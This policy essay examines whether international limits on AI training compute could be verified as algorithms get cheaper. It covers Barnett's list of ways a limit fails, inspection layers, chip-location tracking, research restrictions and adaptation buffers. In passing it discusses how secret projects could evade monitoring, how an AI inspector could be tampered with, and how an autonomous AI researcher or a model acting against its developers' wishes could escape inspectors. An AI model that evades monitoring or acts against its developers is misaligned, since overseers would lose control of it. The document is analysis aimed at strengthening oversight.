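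*L* is hard to know because it measures what inspectors fail to find. It depends on how many chips have escaped tracking and how long the violator is willing to wait, since a small cluster can complete a large run given enough time. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq would have badly underestimated how much enrichment work could escape them. A tenfold error in either *C* or *L* moves the end of the window by 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate.

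The estimates of *g* differ partly because researchers measure different things. Over seven years, better methods made GPT-2 about 50 times cheaper to train. At that rate, the window in the illustration would last about eight years, nearly twice the longest figure in the table.

Progress can also come in jumps. According to a 2024 estimate, the Transformer reduced the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress at the threefold annual rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold reduction at the scale of 2023, which would close a hundredfold window by itself. Another such idea could undermine an agreement that had looked secure.

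But an agreement can change *g*. If restrictions on research reduced the yearly fall to 1.5-fold, the window would last about 11 years with *L* unchanged. This is the main argument for those restrictions, which are the most controversial part of the draft. Its drafters say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but the alternative is to search for ever smaller clusters. At the threefold rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years. Soon afterwards, inspectors would be looking for powerful home computers. Scher and his co-authors doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

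### How governments could lose the option

The formula covers only some of the ways a limit could fail. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, lists 15 and sorts them into four groups. Barnett also judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Group | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | Too many untracked chips; chip factories in more countries; ways to defeat monitoring | The first two are difficult to reverse; failures of monitoring are reversible |
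| Weaker thresholds | Better algorithms; entirely new methods; failed restrictions on research | The first two are almost impossible to reverse; failed restrictions are difficult |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | All are almost impossible to reverse |
| Weaker political support | Dependence on AI; company lobbying; refusal to allow inspections; unwillingness to enforce; changes in world politics | Dependence and changes in world politics are difficult to reverse; the others are reversible |

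Spreading training over many sites could also weaken thresholds.

The groups make each other worse. Untracked chips raise *L*, and better algorithms lower the requirement toward it. A shortage of chips matters less to a secret project if it has a good algorithm, and having more chips likewise helps offset a poor algorithm.

The ratings are one researcher's judgment, but the pattern is plausible. Most of the changes that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or files, which people can copy. Three of the four that he considers reversible are political. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Governments' current reluctance therefore need not be permanent, but algorithms will keep improving while it lasts.

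Barnett argues that no clear signal will mark the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers can't know what a model will be able to do until they train it. There is also no good way to measure whether a model could do AI research well enough to produce a dangerous successor. Governments might therefore realize they had waited too long only after passing that point, so he wants them to act early.

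A sceptic could reply that this reasoning supports acting early at any time, whether or not a real danger is close, because a point of no return that nobody can locate may also be many years away. Barnett answers that governments can preserve the option of a limit at a much lower cost than imposing one. This is a good answer to the worry about cost, but it doesn't help a government decide when to impose a limit.

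### Proving that a model is gone

For an agreement that relies on preventing dangerous models from being trained, the window may close as soon as somebody finishes training the first one, whatever *C* and *L* are by then. Scher and colleagues built their draft around preventing training because controlling a finished model is much harder. Barnett makes the same argument in more detail.

If a government trained such a model, regretted it and deleted every copy, its rivals would want proof. Inspectors could watch technicians erase a drive, but they would also have to show that no other copy existed anywhere. That would be hard because ordinary training leaves many copies, and even the largest open-weight models fit in a terabyte or two. Someone could have taken a copy before the inspectors arrived, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief. Barnett calls verifiable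 deletion an unsolved problem.

Uranium is easier to account for because taking some leaves less behind. Even so, the IAEA has lost track of 440.9 kilograms of Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

If governments can't prove that a model has been deleted, they have to check that nobody is running it, which is a much larger job than watching for training runs. Some large models run on one server with eight chips, and the draft agreement would let anyone keep more chips than that without monitoring. Inspectors would have to lower that limit or distinguish dangerous uses of a model from harmless ones.

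A model that could do AI research could look for better algorithms without any human researchers for inspectors to interview, so *g* might rise just as inspectors lost their best way of limiting it. Developers have strong reasons to build such a model, and its dangers may be less obvious than those of a model that can help design a weapon.

Some agreements would still be possible after a dangerous model has been trained. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, after five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and inspectors have spent decades checking that other countries don't build them. Governments might similarly accept that one or two of them had a dangerous model and try to stop it from spreading. But a model can be copied much faster than a nuclear bomb can be built, and a single leak of the weights could give it to everyone. The owner would have to keep the file secure against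 the best hackers in the world for as long as the agreement lasted.

### What inspectors could check

Two large studies from 2025 are more optimistic about inspection, though they address a slightly different problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework that the IAEA uses for nuclear material. A government first declares its large clusters and what they are doing. Inspectors then must verify that the declared work is real and follows the rules, that the declared clusters are doing no other work, and that no large clusters went undeclared. A violator will target the weakest check, so strength in the others can't make up for it.

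Suppose a company declares that 10,000 chips spent 100 days answering customers' questions. Inspectors could pick some answers at random and repeat the work on chips they trust, to see whether the declared model gives the same results. Power sensors would show how much electricity the company's chips had used. If the declared work accounted for only 80 percent of it, inspectors would ask what the rest was used for.

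Measurements like these have a margin of error. In this example, 5 percent of the cluster is 500 chips, which could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, more than the draft agreement allows in one run. Baker and colleagues expect such methods to work best early in an agreement, when training a dangerous model still takes much more compute than the amount inspectors might miss.

They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which might check the whole agreement by itself if it worked well enough:

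- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Satellite images are not on the list, and Baker and his co-authors treat them as a supplement. The images can help find a suspicious building but show little about the computing inside.

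The last three layers could begin soonest because they need no new technology. They rely on secrets being hard to keep among many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But a secret project could use fewer people and watch them closely. It may also need fewer as AI takes over more of the work, though people would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

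The technical layers could be expensive. If existing chips are too insecure to record their own work reliably, governments might have to replace them. Baker and his co-authors calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Technicians could instead attach separate monitoring devices to existing chips, but precise monitoring might take one device per chip, or millions in all. Putting one on each rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

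Baker and his co-authors also consider these methods only for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. About 3,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft agreement's upper limit. Their findings therefore support a limit near the EU's threshold much better than one at 10²⁴. If *L* were 10²⁵ in the earlier illustration, the window would last only 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate.

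### Whether the tools would arrive in time

Harack, Trager and colleagues found in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious work (their summary table allows five). They think engineers might design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, but new features inside chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's data centres.

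They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that algorithms might improve rapidly, that inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and that a treaty might apply even to secret military work. The last assumption makes verification difficult because a government won't show its most sensitive computing to a rival.

One proposed solution uses a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code calculated from a set of data. The code reveals nothing about the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. A data centre would hand over these codes as it worked. Later, its owner would load the full data into a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. A program there would check that the data matched the codes and that the work had followed the rules, and ideally only the result would leave the building.

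Most of this equipment does not yet exist in a form that governments could rely on to check each other's compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates for building verification into hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one promising family of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related work.

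Researchers have made some progress since. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes software that recognizes training from a chip's memory and power use, without reading the data on it. Another project showed that inspectors can reproduce a model's answers exactly, even on different hardware, if they know enough about the original setup. This makes repeated work much easier to check against the original, because inspectors no longer have to accept an approximate match. Both are still research results, and neither has been tested against a government determined to defeat it.

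Five years is longer than any window in the table, so a secret project could reproduce a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today before the full system was ready. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start earlier, and each new tool would reduce *L* once inspectors began using it. The full system could still be ready in time for a more demanding capability. One that takes 10²⁸ operations today would have a window of 8.4 years at the threefold rate and 5.1 years at the sixfold rate, if *L* stayed at 10²⁴.

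The optimists and pessimists disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft agreement, is also one of Harack's many co-authors. The 2025 studies are mostly about whether governments could check a rule once they had agreed on it, while Barnett asks whether the rule would still prevent the danger by then. Both could be right, since inspectors might one day be able to verify a limit of 10²⁴ operations almost perfectly when training a dangerous model takes only 10²³.

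Baker and his co-authors accept that governments probably can't forever prevent violations of a fixed limit on compute or ability. They would use verification mainly to watch the newest capabilities, so that governments can understand them and prepare defences before they spread. If defenders needed more time, governments could slow chip manufacturing and perhaps restrict large experiments on algorithms, though this would have considerable drawbacks.

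Scher and his co-authors want a halt that could last for decades, because they think it may take that long to learn how to build superintelligence safely. A window of a few years is far too short. Their agreement would also depend heavily on its restrictions on research, and inspectors can't tell from counting chips whether a researcher has had a better idea.

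## What governments can do as the footprint falls

A government that wants to halt AI development has to watch researchers as well as chips. Some people think a halt is necessary because nobody could contain a dangerous model once it existed. Others would concentrate on chips, which remain hard to make even when ideas spread. Still others expect most capabilities to spread and want to use the time before then to prepare.

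### Restricting research

Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check whether others are complying with such limits.

Some of these measures are ordinary police and intelligence work. Inspectors would interview researchers about what they had done since the ban, perhaps with an official from the researcher's country overseeing. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. People who reported a secret project could receive money, anonymity and asylum for their families. Scher models the payments on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has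 paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Known AI companies could keep running their existing models, but an AI system would check all their code for signs of banned research. It would report only those signs, so foreign inspectors would not see trade secrets. The inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system.

Small experiments are the hardest to find. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers needed no more than eight H100s to work out about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft agreement would let anyone keep 16 such chips without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

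Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Scher therefore wants inspectors to check training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret group could still invent a new method, but it would have trouble using the world's largest data centres to develop it.

He also expects the law itself to deter people, and guesses informally that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into more capable AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If that effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed would fall about 1.12-fold a year instead of threefold, and a hundredfold reduction would take 42 years instead of four. This estimate is surely too hopeful, because the remaining researchers would pursue the most promising ideas, a government running a secret project would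 ignore its own ban, and AI models may come to do much of the research themselves. But it shows why supporters think research limits could delay such reductions by decades.

### Freedom, lost benefits and enforcement

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to restricting innocent people because others might misuse their work. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

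Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say where they would stop. Scher doesn't say, because he leaves it to others to decide which research to ban. He acknowledges that governments could use these tools for political repression or carelessly suppress legitimate research, so he favours less intrusive measures, such as whistleblower programmes and automated reviews that involve a person only when something looks wrong. These help with privacy, but a researcher would still need to know which ideas were illegal to work on.

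Slowing AI could also mean losing large benefits. IFP, a Washington think tank, warns that it could delay new medicines and economic growth. MIRI's researchers reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the danger of going beyond them outweighs the lost benefits. Whether it does depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research. IFP proposes a narrower policy than the halt in MIRI's draft. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky, and a company that crossed one of these thresholds would have incentives to move staff and chips into safety research, defences or useful products. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. This policy would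 give up less than a halt would, but it would also leave the world with more capable models, which MIRI's draft is meant to prevent.

### Tracking chips and limiting who can make them

Governments can control chips without policing ideas. Barnett recommends keeping chipmaking machines out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections later. He would also have small customers rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips, and would build into each new chip a location device that nobody could switch off. IFP wants the Commerce Department to keep a register of who has bought American chips.

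American policy has moved partly in this direction, mainly to keep advanced computing from China:

| Measure | What it does | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | Requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Licences for five more countries | Covers advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies | In force since 19 November |
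| AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 | Would have required licences worldwide and controlled exports of some model weights | Mostly rescinded in November; never enforced |
| Chip Security Act | Would require checks on where exported chips are | Under consideration for the annual defence bill in mid-November |
| MATCH Act | Would extend controls on an important type of chipmaking machine to all of China | Proposed for the same bill |

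The first three rows follow Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres already serving Chinese companies on this scale have until February 2027 to get a licence.

The remote-access rule applies above the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, more than twice the draft agreement's upper limit for a training run. The rule may slow companies trying to build the most capable models, but nobody could use it to enforce a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations.

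Controls on manufacturing seem to have worked better than controls on sales. IFP estimates that American chip production yields 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China's, but that the United States has only about ten times as much available to use. It attributes the smaller lead to approved sales, smuggling, weak enforcement against front companies that order chips from foreign factories, and cloud rental. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand. The November rule addresses that kind of rental.

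The amount of smuggling is uncertain. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to a second-hand news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is enough power for about a million H100s, and even 1 percent of them could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Chips in China are not necessarily hidden from a future inspector, but smuggled chips are the most likely to lack accurate records.

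Location checks could make chip smuggling harder. In one method, a chip answers signals from trusted computers. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick enough answer proves that the chip is nearby. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's staff told him they could do it, though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

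The bill may also allow weaker checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets officials choose periodic audits instead of location signals. An owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move the chips. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, which would cover only newly exported chips and not those exported earlier.

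A determined government might also train a model across many small clusters. MIRI reports a simulation by Robi Rahman in which a developer exceeded 10²⁶ operations this way with less than $4 billion of hardware. Few groups have that much money, and buying so many chips should leave traces, but an agreement would still have to deal with governments that can afford the hardware.

### Countries on the wrong side of the controls

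Chip controls also hurt business and relations with other countries. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Protests from allied governments had already helped persuade the Trump administration to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The United States now requires licences for five countries that were not under an arms embargo because it suspects that chips pass through them to China.

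Restrictions give excluded countries a reason to build their own supply, as West Germany and the Netherlands had with reactor fuel. China has the same incentive to make its own chips and chipmaking machines, and if it succeeded, inspectors would have more factories to watch. Supporters of the restrictions reply that chipmaking is far harder to reproduce than centrifuge technology. They may be right for many years, but China would still have a strong reason to keep trying.

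IFP sees the American lead as useful in negotiations, because a country that is ahead has room to slow down and something to offer. The Chinese government might see the policy of preserving that lead as an attempt to keep China permanently behind. Kemp's advice to address why governments want a weapon applies here, since a country that feels threatened by American AI will be reluctant to accept limits on its own AI.

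### Building verification tools before anyone agrees to use them

Governments could verify a halt today by crude means. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, they could switch off their AI chips and let rivals inspect them. This would also stop the chips' useful work. Better tools would let inspectors allow some work and forbid the rest. IFP warns that without such tools, an agreement to control the pace of AI development could end up pausing it.

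IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on these tools. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing. The consortium would decide what inspectors must be able to check and by when, fund the work, and give researchers hardware to experiment on. One advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions, more than most university laboratories could pay.

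IFP proposes a competition in which each team would get a small cluster, run real AI work on it, and sign mock agreements with the other teams about what the cluster was allowed to do. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The consortium would then help build a full data centre with the best tools and ask intelligence agencies to attack it.

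One of those tools could be an AI inspector that would examine a company's private records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory of everything else erased. This might get around a government's refusal to show secrets to a rival, but both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

IFP argues that even if governments paid for these tools and never reached an agreement, companies could use them to prove other things, such as that they had left dangerous virology data out of a model's training. The cost also looks small beside the roughly $1 trillion a year that companies are starting to invest in AI. A more serious worry is that the tools may arrive too late.

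### Using the delay before a capability spreads

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner doubts that governments could keep an old capability scarce for long. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would at first monitor enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. This has not happened with nuclear technology, because a uranium bomb still needs enriched uranium.

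After a capability appears in leading models, it takes time to become widely available. Toner proposes treating this time as an *adaptation buffer*, when governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen defences. The idea resembles Heim and Pilz's critical period, but Toner adds two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay releasing the weights of a risky model, and better testing can reveal a danger sooner.

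*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal of adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. Hospitals, for instance, can rehearse working without their computers. That preparation is useful regardless of who attacks them or which model the attacker uses.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, but they think how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will. In their view, AI executives and many of the industry's harshest critics both concentrate on what models can do and neglect the institutions that have to adapt.

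Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives computer security as a precedent. For years, free programs have found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers could use these programs, but so could defenders, who also had better access to their own systems. They admit that the early years of the internet were rough, with teenagers bringing down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly protected.

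Leading AI models can help defenders while only a selected group of them has access. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that use their models to find flaws before attackers do. IFP would add a three-year national effort to repair widely used software and protect essential services. But IFP also estimates that open-weight and Chinese models are only about eight months behind the leaders, so most of the repairs would come after attackers had the first dangerous models. The repairs would still help against later models, which would be better at hacking. IFP says that AI's hacking ability doubles roughly every five months, or about seven times over the three years.

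Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Epoch AI's experiment with attacks on Firefox shows that they may have little time to do so. Hospitals with old equipment often can't update it.

Resilience also requires many organizations to act at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at coordinating this, and they think this weakness helps explain why restricting a few AI companies is tempting. One official can issue an order to a company, but preparing thousands of hospitals takes legislation, money and years of dull work.

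### Attacks that are hard to defend against

Biology is the strongest reason to doubt resilience. IFP, which supports investing in resilience, says attackers have a huge advantage there. Attackers are limited mostly by a lack of information and practical skill, and AI may supply both. Defence depends more on factories, stockpiles and buildings, which AI can't produce nearly as fast. Vaccinating a country, for example, takes much longer than sending out a software fix, which a company can do overnight.

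Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, and that governments can obstruct access to each. Better controls on DNA orders and synthesis machines would help whether or not the attacker used AI. IFP also recommends spending $80 million a year on early detection of new diseases, as well as stockpiling respirators, maintaining spare vaccine-manufacturing capacity and improving indoor air quality. Respirators and clean air work against many diseases, so officials can prepare them without knowing which disease is coming.

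These measures would reduce the harm from an attack but would not reliably prevent one, and Toner doesn't claim they would. She thinks the buffer could be too short, and she is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She limits her argument to people misusing AI, and is much less confident that society could adapt in time to a model that acts against its developers' wishes.

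### Combining the approaches

The approaches need different amounts of time. MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last decades, so their research restrictions must greatly extend the verification window. Chip controls need the window to last only while governments make use of the time. IFP thinks training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would use up a hundredfold margin within two years. In the best case, American policy could also extend the lead over China to just over two years.

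Governments can prepare without a verification window, but they need some time before the capability reaches attackers. If a company publishes a dangerous model's weights, attackers can get the capability while the verification window for training is still open.

Many of the measures work well together. Chip tracking would help inspectors enforce a halt, and by slowing smuggling it would also help governments that only want more time to prepare. IFP's version of pacing would move computing power from AI research to defence. Respirators and secure hospital computers would be useful under any policy, even if that policy failed.

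The approaches conflict most over the leading models. Toner and IFP want defenders to use them before attackers can, which requires somebody to build them. MIRI's researchers want to halt development of the dangerous ones, because a model that can repair the world's software may also be able to attack it or speed up AI research. Under a halt, defenders could keep using existing models, and attackers would have no stronger ones. But if somebody broke the agreement and built a stronger model, defenders would be behind.

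Kapoor and Narayanan also disagree with Toner about publishing weights. They fear that a ban on open-weight models would lead to government control over what researchers can share, while Toner supports delaying risky releases. A delay of several months is the easiest of these policies to combine with the others. Honest users lose some access during the delay, but the developer can still publish the model later.
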